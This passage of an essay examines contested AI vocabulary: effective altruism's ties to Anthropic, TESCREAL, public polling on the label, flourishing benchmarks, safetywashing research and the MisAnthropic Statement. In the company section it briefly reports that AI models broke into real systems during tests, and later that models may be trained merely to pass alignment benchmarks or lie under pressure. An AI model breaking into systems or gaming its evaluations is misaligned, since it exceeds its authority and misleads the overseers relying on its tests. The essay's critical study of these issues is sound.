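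The label's reputation suffered again in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to reinstate him within days. The board explained little, and rumours spread. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* describes one of the most prominent, that the "EAs" on the board were ready to destroy the company rather than hand it to the "e/accs" on the staff. People close to the movement still disagree about this. In the comments on a 2025 forum post, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda called the story false. Nanda thought that Altman's alleged lying to the board was reason enough for the dismissal, and pointed out that Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors whose votes were necessary, was not known to be an effective altruist. Another commenter answered that the complaints were mostly about safety procedures and that both sides soon treated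 the affair as a referendum on effective altruism. They could both be right, since the first claim is about why the board voted as it did and the second is about how people interpreted the vote.

They were arguing under burner2 (2025), *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a post whose pseudonymous author accused Anthropic's leaders of playing down obvious ties to the movement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge. Three of the movement's largest funders had invested early in the company. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can, at least in theory, exercise significant control over Anthropic. The author wanted Anthropic to admit that many people there were motivated by the movement's principles, but didn't ask it to call itself an effective altruist company.

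Most of these facts are easy to check. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, also reports that many early employees came from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has since likened the relationship to overlapping with a political ideology without having a political affiliation. That seems fairer than denying the connection. It also matches a comment under the post by an Anthropic employee who does identify as an effective altruist. The employee thought the company was far closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but far less close than the movement's own organisations.

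People may avoid the label for ordinary reasons, such as having changed their minds or not wanting to answer for strangers. But Ben West, another commenter, pointed out that if people take the movement's money and recruits and never mention that these were useful, fewer people will support it.

Denying the label may not help. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, sorts Anthropic's newly rich employees into open effective altruists, people who are "hiding in plain sight" and people who are at least curious. An employee who says "I'm not one" could be placed in the second category whether or not they are hiding anything. Spiked's *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (2026) finds the movement's principles in the "constitution", the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. A critic could test this by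 looking for rules that effective altruists would endorse and most other people wouldn't, which would exclude a rule against lying.

### TESCREAL, doomers and decels

Other names in this argument come from opponents, including "TESCREAL", which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres set out in a 2024 paper. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these are beliefs about how technology could transform humanity or its distant future. Gebru and Torres treat them as one bundle because they share ideas, people and donors.

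According to Jaiswal's summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2025), Gebru and Torres object that companies promise a "safe" artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose applications nobody has defined. Engineers can test a system for a particular task, but not one that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres argue that much of the motivation for building AGI anyway comes from the TESCREAL ideologies, whose values, in DAIR's account, go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' prejudices survive among people who build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups. They want researchers to work on systems with defined tasks.

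The part about testing is the strongest and doesn't depend on the rest. Khlaaf and Myers West reach a similar conclusion from how authorities certify aircraft, without mentioning eugenics. The history is partly right too, since Justen also traces the existential-risk community to the Extropians' mailing list. But the origin of an idea is poor evidence about its present merits. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, and researchers still use their methods to measure racial bias in hiring software. Showing that the prejudice survives requires evidence from what people now say or what their systems do.

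Another objection is that the bundle includes people who want opposite things. Some effective altruists spend their careers trying to stop companies from building AGI, while others have never worked on AI and donate to malaria charities. Gebru and Torres can answer that people who fear AGI and people who long for it both expect it to determine humanity's future. That is true of many of them, but it doesn't explain why anyone builds AGI. For the companies, profit is a simpler and probably better explanation.

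"Doomer" combines a forecast, a policy and a mood that need not go together. Someone can think catastrophe is likely and oppose every law against it, or think it unlikely and want a pause just in case. Big Technology's profile of Dario Amodei reports that some people see him as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI down and shut out the competition, while he claims to be among the most bullish people about how fast AI will improve. He has also claimed to be better at explaining AI's benefits than some self-described optimists or accelerationists, according to Fortune. Nolan reports that more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They think Amodei is moving much too fast, and they demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI.

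"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is what e/acc supporters call people who want AI to develop more slowly. The label can be accurate, since it refers to a policy, but it also hints that the person dislikes progress in general. Opponents of the existential-risk community have also helped to tie the word "safety" to it. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* calls the extreme warnings "doomsaying" and the people who give them "the A.I. safety people". A newcomer who learned the terms there would conclude that safety means worrying about extinction.

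### When affiliation is evidence

The fact that someone is an effective altruist or owns shares in Anthropic can be a good reason to trust them less, but only when we have to take their word for something.

Suppose an independent engineer would call a new model safe 90% of the time if it is safe, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the model is safe should be about 82% confident after the engineer approves it (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)). A shareholder might approve it 95% of the time if it is safe and 80% of the time if it isn't, so the shareholder's approval should raise the same person's confidence only to about 54%. The conflict of interest makes the approval almost useless as evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous, so it gives the listener no reason to go below 50%.

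An affiliation matters most when someone offers a forecast, a private estimate or a test that outsiders can't repeat. Jason, a commenter on the post about Anthropic, applied this point to the whole movement. If effective altruists believe their allies hold vast wealth in one AI company and will spend it on the movement's causes, they may treat that company too leniently or its rivals too harshly. Jason thought outsiders could then reasonably expect the movement to prove that its policy proposals were free of this influence. Critics of the company might also keep quiet because their funders own shares in it, even if the funders would never punish them.

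The same reasoning gives extra weight to people who speak against their own side. The Anthropic employee noted that much of the strongest opposition to the company also comes from people associated with effective altruism. When those opponents call the company reckless, their affiliation, if anything, makes the criticism more credible.

When an author's reasons are public, citing the author's affiliation doesn't answer them. If an effective altruist publishes a proof, or an experiment that anyone can rerun, a critic can look for a mistake in it, and calling the author a "TESCREAList" doesn't identify one. The affiliation may still be worth knowing, because a reader with limited time might check that author's work more carefully or ask what the author chose not to study. Andreessen's investments are a reason to do the same with arguments for acceleration.

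### What the public makes of the name

Most Americans have no view of effective altruism, because they have never heard of it. Elsey and Moss (2025), in *Wave 2 of Pulse*, surveyed about 5,600 US adults for the research organisation Rethink Priorities and weighted the results to match the population. They included an invented term to identify people who claim to recognise any term that sounds plausible.

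| Name | Share who said they had heard of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 62% |
| "Effective giving" | 21% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% |
| FTX | 16% |
| "Effective altruism" | 12% |
| "Globally neutral advocacy" (invented) | 8% |
| "Longtermism" | 5% |

When asked to explain effective altruism in their own words, only 1–2% of adults in the survey seemed to know what it was. Of these, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Among those who passed the stricter of two tests of knowing the term, people who had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 from those who hadn't. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it rests on few people, since 2% of 5,600 is only 112. It also doesn't prove that news of the fraud changed anyone's mind, because people who follow technology news may differ in other ways. In the previous year's survey, *Pulse 2024* (Elsey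 and Moss, 2024), 51% of those who passed the stricter test viewed effective altruism positively and 38% negatively, but with so few people the change since then could easily be chance.

The scandals therefore seem to have damaged the name mainly among a small group of technology workers, journalists and officials. These people matter a good deal to an AI company, which may explain why its leaders avoid a label that hardly any of their customers would recognise.

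Rethink Priorities also tested the terms themselves by splitting about 2,100 US adults into three groups, which rated a set of terms, descriptions of their meanings, or both together. People liked "effective altruism" less without a description, mostly because more of them were neutral about a phrase they didn't understand. They liked "effective giving" about equally well with or without one. The word "effective" therefore doesn't seem to put people off by itself, though the study didn't test it separately. "Longtermism" received the lowest ratings in all three groups.

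In a separate test with about 1,200 British adults, who saw names with descriptions, "AI safety" scored slightly higher than "effective altruism" and far higher than "longtermism". The researchers had opened prediction markets on some of the results, and the forecasters got four out of six wrong, which suggests that people inside a movement are not very good at guessing how its vocabulary sounds to others. The forecasters had expected "effective altruism" to beat "global catastrophic risk reduction", for instance, but it lost.

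These tests have a practical purpose. Rethink Priorities' clients include Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and more than 80% of its survey team's projects are private commissions, so the published results may not be typical. The Centre was choosing phrases for its website when Prasad and Moss (2025), in *Framing EA*, tested several on 1,453 US adults. Taglines with "doing good better", the title of a book by MacAskill, did consistently worse than the others. Prasad and Moss then ran a cleaner experiment with 1,006 people, using pairs of taglines that differed only in whether they said "doing good better" or "doing the most good". The second phrase did considerably better both times, on whether people would support the idea and whether they wanted to learn more.

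This is surprising if the name "effective altruism" puts people off by boasting, since "the most good" is a bigger boast. One reader suggested that "better" invites people to compare the movement's way of doing good with their own, and to feel criticized. If that is right, the guide-dog trainers and the officials in Zurich had the typical reaction, which is to resent being told that they have been doing good badly rather than to resent a stranger's ambition to do an enormous amount of it.

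## Flourishing: a positive goal with several owners

Anyone who wants to do the most good needs some idea of what is good for people, which is often called "flourishing." The word is a common translation of *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's term for the best human life. Aristotle thought such a life consists of virtuous activity, so people can't tell whether they are flourishing from their feelings alone. On his view, a swindler isn't flourishing even if he is always cheerful.

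Other traditions disagree about what the best life contains. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) mentions Confucian thinkers, who emphasise harmony and duties to others, and Buddhists, for whom flourishing means freedom from craving. It sorts theories of well-being into four families. A good life may consist of pleasure and satisfaction, getting what one wants, having things that are good for people whether or not they want them (such as close relationships), or exercising human capacities well. The swindler may do very well by the first two standards and badly by the last.

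Tyler VanderWeele's group at Harvard, the Human Flourishing Program, measures flourishing with a survey. VanderWeele defines flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) explains that he chose five domains that nearly everyone wants for their own sake: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, a sense of purpose, good character, and close relationships. A longer version adds financial and material stability, which helps sustain the other five. People rate themselves, even on whether they act "to promote good in all circumstances", so a dishonest person with little self-knowledge could score well on character. A related study is following about 200,000 people in 22 countries.

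### Who wants AI to promote flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want alignment research to aim at good lives as well as at avoiding harm. They compare the field to twentieth-century psychology, which mostly studied illness until "positive psychology" began to study what makes life go well. They define "positive alignment" as building AI that stays safe and actively supports flourishing, in ways users largely choose for themselves. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety broadly but still place this kind of work outside it.

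AI companies have moved some way in this direction. Since December 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, has included the instruction to "love humanity, be curious, be warm". In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for honesty, care and open-mindedness. Laukkonen and colleagues welcome both but want the companies to add specific goals for users' well-being. The lack of such goals is a gap, because the passages they cite mainly describe the model's character, and a warm chatbot could still leave its user lonelier. Pat Gelsinger, executive chair of Gloo, a technology company for churches and other faith organisations, goes further. He calls human flourishing "the ultimate standard" for AI in Gloo's *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs*.

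The Vatican has its own vocabulary. Its 2025 note *Antiqua et nova* argued that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on "safeguarding the human person", warned that AI could erode human judgement, deepen inequality and make war easier. In September the Pope told a conference in Rome that innovation should serve human dignity and the common good, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns*. The common good belongs to a community, so a survey of individuals can miss it. A chatbot might make each user a little happier but still weaken a neighbourhood where people used to ask one another for help.

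Some religious scholars complain that chatbots leave faith out. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes research in which four American universities, three Christian and one Jewish, surveyed 1,125 US adults and tested 27 models. People expected religion to come up in 59% of answers about grief, but it came up in 16%. On ethical questions, such as whether to lie to a friend, the figures were 45% and 5%. David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, said that models send people to parents, friends and therapists, but not to "a pastor, a rabbi, an imam".

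The gap is large, but it doesn't mean chatbots should mention religion in 59% of answers about grief. People can expect religion to come up without wanting it to, and an individual user may differ from the average American. The researchers want models to recognise when religion is relevant without assuming that a user wants it. Their other main result complicates the view that chatbots are secular. When people asked about converting, the models favoured Catholicism, Sikhism and the Baha'i faith, and leaned against atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses.

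### How a chatbot gets a flourishing score

Gloo's Flourishing AI Benchmark scores models on VanderWeele's six domains and a seventh, faith and spirituality. It works roughly like this:

1. The model answers 807 questions (1,229 in the first version). Some have a correct answer, such as which prayer is the most important in Judaism. Others are open, such as "Is it better to pay off debt or save money?"
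2. A second language model, playing an expert in the relevant dimension, marks each open answer. In the 2025 version it answered 25 yes-or-no questions with different weights. Promoting harmful behaviour cost 100 points, enough to reduce any answer to zero.
3. "Experts" in the other six dimensions also mark the answer if they think it bears on their subject. The Relationships judge might mark advice on a pension that suggests talking to one's family.
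4. Each dimension gets three scores out of 100: one for factual questions, one for its own open questions, and one for relevant answers to other dimensions' questions. The dimension's score is their geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together.
5. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions, so a very low score in one of them drags down the total more than it would in an ordinary average.

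OpenAI's o3, the best model in the first round, scored 74 on facts about religion, 43 on open questions about faith, and 25 for its handling of faith in answers on other subjects. Its Faith score was the cube root of the product of these three scores, or about 43. Its overall score was 72, and would have been 78 without the Faith dimension.

Six points is a lot for a dimension that VanderWeele left out. He treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like family, work and education, rather than as part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because research by the Barna Group found that people with an active church life tend to flourish more. That is a poor reason, since it would also justify adding education as an eighth dimension. Their other, better reason is that for many believers, communion with God is central to what flourishing means.

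The judge also has a lot of discretion in marking. Three of the 25 questions, worth 12 of the 30.25 available points, are about whether an answer reflects the "principles" of the dimension. (Hilliard and colleagues give the maximum as 32.5, but the weights they list don't add up to that. If the list is right, a perfect answer would score 93, just above their target of 90.) Even the factual questions include moral judgements, such as whether helping a friend escape from prison is clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020".

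Gloo also has a Christian version, which Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) set out in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*. It keeps the questions and the method of combining scores but has judges mark by Christian standards. The newest results, in Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), cover 36 models tested in June:

| Dimension | General version, average | Christian version, average | Difference |
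|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Happiness | 82 | 66 | −16 |
| Meaning | 74 | 59 | −15 |
| Finances | 84 | 72 | −12 |
| Relationships | 84 | 75 | −9 |
| Character | 70 | 61 | −9 |
| Health | 81 | 75 | −6 |

GPT-5.5 Pro and three other OpenAI models led the general version with scores of 83 or 84. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini led the Christian version with 78, four points below their general scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 18 points lower on the Christian version than on the general one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 19 points lower.

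These scores are less stable than they look. The average general score for Faith rose from 35 in the first round, in 2025, to 79 that December, but Gloo had revised the questions and the judges in between, so the rise can't be due entirely to better models. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the factual Character questions then fell from 83% in December to 37% in June. Over the same period, GPT OSS 120B went from zero to the 70s and 80s on several questions about faith. OpenAI has published that model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the model shouldn't have changed. Chance or some difference in how Gloo ran the test is a likelier explanation. Gloo admits that the judge models may change in ways it can't control.

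Gloo also has a stake in the results. In December, the only model that did better on the Christian version than on the general one was a DeepSeek model fitted with Gloo's own guardrails. The guardrails may work as Gloo intended, but a church choosing a chatbot would want an independent check.

### One inheritance, two good lives

Suppose a nurse inherits $20,000, owes the same amount on a student loan at 5% interest, and asks a chatbot the benchmark's question of whether to pay off debt or save. A sensible financial planner would tell her to keep a few months' expenses in reserve, compare the 5% with what her savings would earn after tax, and consider how much the debt worries her. This advice assumes the money is hers and that its purpose is her own security and peace of mind.

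In the Christian view that Skytland and colleagues describe, God has entrusted the money to her to serve others. A good answer would therefore also discuss whom it could help, and might advise her to give $2,000 away first. She couldn't also use that $2,000 to reduce her loan, so the planner's answer and the Christian one can't both be best. A general judge could score the planner's advice highly while a Christian judge marked it down. Gloo reports that some answers about money did lose points for lacking a "stewardship framing".

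The chatbot could ask the nurse what matters to her, but Skytland and colleagues wouldn't accept that as neutral. They use the term "Procedural Secularism" for the habit of avoiding theological commitments, putting individual autonomy first and speaking in therapeutic language, and they think repeated exposure to it teaches users a secular view of life. They are right that asking the nurse for her values assumes her values should settle the matter. But asking still seems the fairer default. A Christian can reply that she gives a tenth of her income to her church, and the chatbot can plan around that, whereas an atheist who gets a lesson on stewardship hasn't been asked what she values. The benchmark doesn't measure the effects of repeated exposure, because it marks single answers and doesn't follow users.

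### Is safety too low a bar?

Laukkonen and colleagues argue for a positive goal mainly because safety gives AI developers a "floor without ceiling". A chatbot can obey every prohibition and still flatter its users, or do a student's homework so well that the student learns nothing. They add that a list of forbidden acts can't cover everything an increasingly capable system might do, and that safety rules contain moral choices that developers rarely acknowledge. For example, a model that refuses to help build a bomb may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently.

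Some of these complaints apply only to a narrow idea of safety. The student who learns nothing is worse off than before the chatbot arrived, and the harm-reduction conception already covers that harm. A positive goal adds benefits whose absence nobody would notice, such as teaching a student who would otherwise have learned just as little. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest measuring this by whether an assistant helps people finish a task while building the skills to do it alone. That is a clearer target than "flourishing", and a company could test it.

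They also hope that a model aiming at people's good would avoid flattery and similar faults without a separate rule for each. Their evidence is that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms. This is only an analogy, and it could fail for AI if a model learned to produce whatever its judges recognise as caring.

Critics of the goal can reply that people agree more readily on what to avoid than on how to live, a point Laukkonen and colleagues concede. Whoever decides how to measure flourishing also decides, to some extent, what a good life is. If a gambler wants to borrow £2,000 before tonight's match, an assistant devoted to his flourishing might refuse to help, and he could reasonably object that he hadn't asked it to run his life.

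Laukkonen and colleagues answer that people should authorise such guidance themselves. If the gambler had told the assistant last month to keep him from betting, it would be carrying out his own plan by refusing tonight. They also want many institutions to adapt models to different communities, rather than have one company or government set values for everyone. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to follow the Communist Party's "core socialist values".

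Consent works well for the gambler who planned ahead, but the developer's default applies to anyone who has never changed the settings. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an assistant may override what a user asks for. Letting communities choose also takes a side, because it puts liberty and pluralism first, and Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that some traditions rank such values below collective stability or institutional authority. Still, people who dislike a pluralist default can usually choose something stricter, which is much easier than opting out of a strict default that allows no alternatives.

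### Does anyone control the word?

"Flourishing" easily meets the first condition for capture, since philosophers, believers and psychologists all had legitimate uses for it before anyone applied it to chatbots. It doesn't seem to meet the others. Gloo's definition applies to Gloo's own benchmark, and Laukkonen and colleagues, who cite that benchmark, complain that it tests only single questions and answers. There is no sign that anyone has lost a grant, a post or a hearing because of a rival's definition. No group's use has prevailed yet, so there is no success for money or position to explain.

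AI companies are best placed to gain control, because their defaults reach more people than any benchmark does. Some have invited the public to help. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 people draft principles for a model, and the model trained on them showed less social bias with no loss of performance. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed parts of its Model Spec that respondents disagreed with. But it kept the final say and rejected some of their proposals, including customised political content, because it considered them too risky. It may well have been right about the risks.

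Large buyers could also gain control over the definition of flourishing. If a large school system bought only chatbots with a minimum score on one flourishing benchmark, developers would have good reason to train their models to score well with that benchmark's judges. A Buddhist or humanist group with a different list of dimensions would then have to persuade the school system before developers had much reason to listen.

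## Companies: safety as a brand and as a claim to be tested

On 19 November 2026, hours before Anthropic's shares began trading, its president, Daniela Amodei, told an audience at the Nasdaq that the company was unlike other technology firms. Nolan reports that she gave its "safety-first" culture as the main reason. The day before, a coalition that included two Nobel laureates had called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Prospective investors would have needed to ask what each side meant by "safe".

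### What companies do with the words

Some companies put the word "safe" in their name. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence with two partners. That June they called the phrase "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap". With this name, the company calls a product safe before anyone has built it. But the name also gives critics a standard, because the company would find it hard to explain releasing something dangerous under it.

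A company can also answer a question about safety by describing what it already does. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". The company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But Coxon thought it reckless to keep developing advanced AI at all, and good safeguards on present models don't address that objection. On a charitable reading, Anthropic cited what it could show, and safeguards against bioweapons are part of safety.

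Anthropic did something similar with "misaligned" when its models broke into real systems during tests. In a letter to Congress, it said the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a claim it later walked back. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety, includes this example in a list of complaints that appears in the post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The letter may have been only a hasty judgement.

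"Frontier" often replaces plainer words such as "most powerful". In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as ones that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The word suggests exploration more than danger. A model also stops being "frontier" when a stronger one appears, even though it is as dangerous as before. But people need a word for the strongest current models, and a law can define "frontier" precisely. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

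"Scaling" means training larger models with more computing power, so "responsible scaling" presupposes that a company will keep doing it. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*) but kept the policy's name. City AM still described the policy that September as setting out when to slow development. A reader who knew only the name could not have told that the policy had changed. But the company's intention to scale was always clear from the name, and any policy for a new technology will need revising.

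OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement between its tax filings for 2023 and 2024. The 2023 filing gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", while the 2024 filing says that artificial general intelligence should benefit "all of humanity". OpenAI may only have been making its documents match, since the newer wording goes back to its 2018 charter, which has a separate section on long-term safety.

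One odd practice is to warn about a product's dangers while selling it. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reports. In the same share offering, the company promised that AI would "improve how humans live", according to CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"*. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a significantly more capable model, and called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. A company can, without contradiction, want a rule that binds all developers and keep competing until that rule exists.

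Warnings can make a product sound powerful, but American companies also have to tell investors about serious risks, and many of Anthropic's staff clearly believe their warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote after Coxon's resignation that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. A marketing department would be unlikely to choose such statements ten weeks before a share sale.

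### Measuring safetywashing

A company's boast about a test score is easier to examine than the motives behind its name or slogan. Safetywashing, a term modelled on "ethics washing", means presenting products, capability gains or weak measures as progress in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied one form of it in *Safetywashing*. A company trains a bigger model, the model scores higher on a "safety" benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and the company advertises the higher score as progress in safety, although any bigger model would have scored higher.

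To find out which benchmarks allow this, they worked as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering such things as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
2. They rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and the same spread, so that no test dominated.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of rescaled scores and *v* the list of weights, model *i* gets the capability score Σⱼ *Bᵢⱼvⱼ*. The scores ran from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models.
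4. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. A value of 100% means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

For comparison, the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%. The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues therefore treated anything near those figures as a sign that a "safety" benchmark mostly measures capability, and anything below 40% as low. A higher score means safer behaviour in every row here:

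| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
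| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding prejudice when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

These numbers describe older models like Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they are still interesting because they don't follow the division between the camps. Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety, for machine learning researchers, as goals that experiments can separate from general progress in capability. Most of the work on bias fits that definition better than the standard tests of "alignment" do. So does work on sycophancy, which got worse as models became more capable. The two benchmarks for supervising smarter systems fit the definition poorly, and Ren and colleagues say that this line of research appealed mainly to effective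 altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

A score can also mix two things that sound alike, calibration and accuracy. A forecaster is "calibrated" if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Suppose one model is always 70% sure and is right 70% of the time, while another is always 95% sure and is right 95% of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero. But researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. The first model's Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the second's is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The second model scores better because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that rankings by Brier score matched rankings by accuracy at 95.5% for language models, against 20.1% for calibration error.

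The 40% line shouldn't be given much weight. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true one from about −6% to 64%, by the usual approximation. Many of the models are also close relatives, which adds to the uncertainty. A low correlation also proves little by itself, as Ren and colleagues accept, since a benchmark with random scores would pass.

A more important objection is that a real gain in safety may also correlate with capability. A chatbot that understands language better will miss fewer hints that a teenager is suicidal, and a car that sees better will hit fewer cyclists. Ren and colleagues themselves say that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents. If so, a company that reports the improvement is telling the truth, and its customers are safer. But it can't honestly credit the improvement to its safety researchers, or suggest that a rival with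 an equally capable model lacks it. A donor who wants to fund work that wouldn't happen anyway can use the correlation as a guide, but it is little help to a parent choosing a chatbot.

Ren and co-authors followed their own advice in 2025 with a benchmark called MASK, which separates honesty from accuracy. It records what a model says is true without pressure, then gives it a reason to lie and checks whether it contradicts itself. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Developers now commonly report GPQA as a test of scientific knowledge, as the correlations suggested it was. The worry about benchmarks has also shifted. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies report various alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

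### The MisAnthropic Statement

Dan Hendrycks, who co-authored the safetywashing study, is executive director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. On 18 November 2026 CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI before anyone else, despite its own warnings that such AI might escape human control or leave too much power in a few hands. They also accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to resist what they call a "reckless attempt to amass power" for everyone's supposed benefit. In a short preface, they say they single out Anthropic, although its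 rivals are racing too, because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation to get ahead.

The list of signatories is more surprising than the text. It includes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who both belong to the existential-risk community, and Roman Yampolskiy, who has the best-known claim to have coined "AI safety". Émile Torres, whose entry reads "Anti-TESCREAL Activist", also signed, as did Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos. Other signatories include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, three Fields medallists, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, the head of the Authors Guild and a former prime minister of Nepal. The list had passed 1,000 names by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN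 #86*. Hendrycks told reporters that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

The signatories can hardly all mean the same thing by "safe". Someone who wants AI as fast as possible may have signed because of the lobbying, and someone who wants a pause may have signed because of the race. The sentence is what Star and Griesemer call a boundary object, loose enough for each group to read in its own way. The statement is therefore good evidence that many different people distrust Anthropic's use of the word, but weaker evidence for any particular charge.

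In its announcement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which Constantin summarises, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave three reasons for this judgement. It said that Anthropic warns about AI that builds better AI while also pitching it to investors as a core advantage, that the company dropped its commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

Nobody disputes that Anthropic dropped the commitments, but it is doubtful that it did so "quietly". At the time, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business" in a press report that the institute reproduces. Khlaaf thought the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" that no longer benefited it, and that it had always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about ordinary errors and misuse. The argument for dropping the pledge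 was that a company that pauses alone falls behind and does little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* responds that this reasoning feeds a vicious circle, in which looser commitments speed up the race and the faster race becomes a reason to loosen them further.

Dario Amodei had already responded to most of these complaints in October, in a long reply to Calvin's list. He argues for what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company that builds AI responsibly and still succeeds will push its competitors to do the same. He says such a company has much more influence if it is at the frontier. He listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a cost to its business: backing SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, putting strong biological safeguards on its models, delaying the release of its model Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in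 China. He conceded some mistakes and defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. After the statement came out, a spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained "true to our vision".

Sacrifices are better evidence than slogans, because a company that wanted only a reputation for safety would look for easier ways to get it. Mowshowitz, who reprints Amodei's reply, agrees that the company made real sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced several of them. He concludes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

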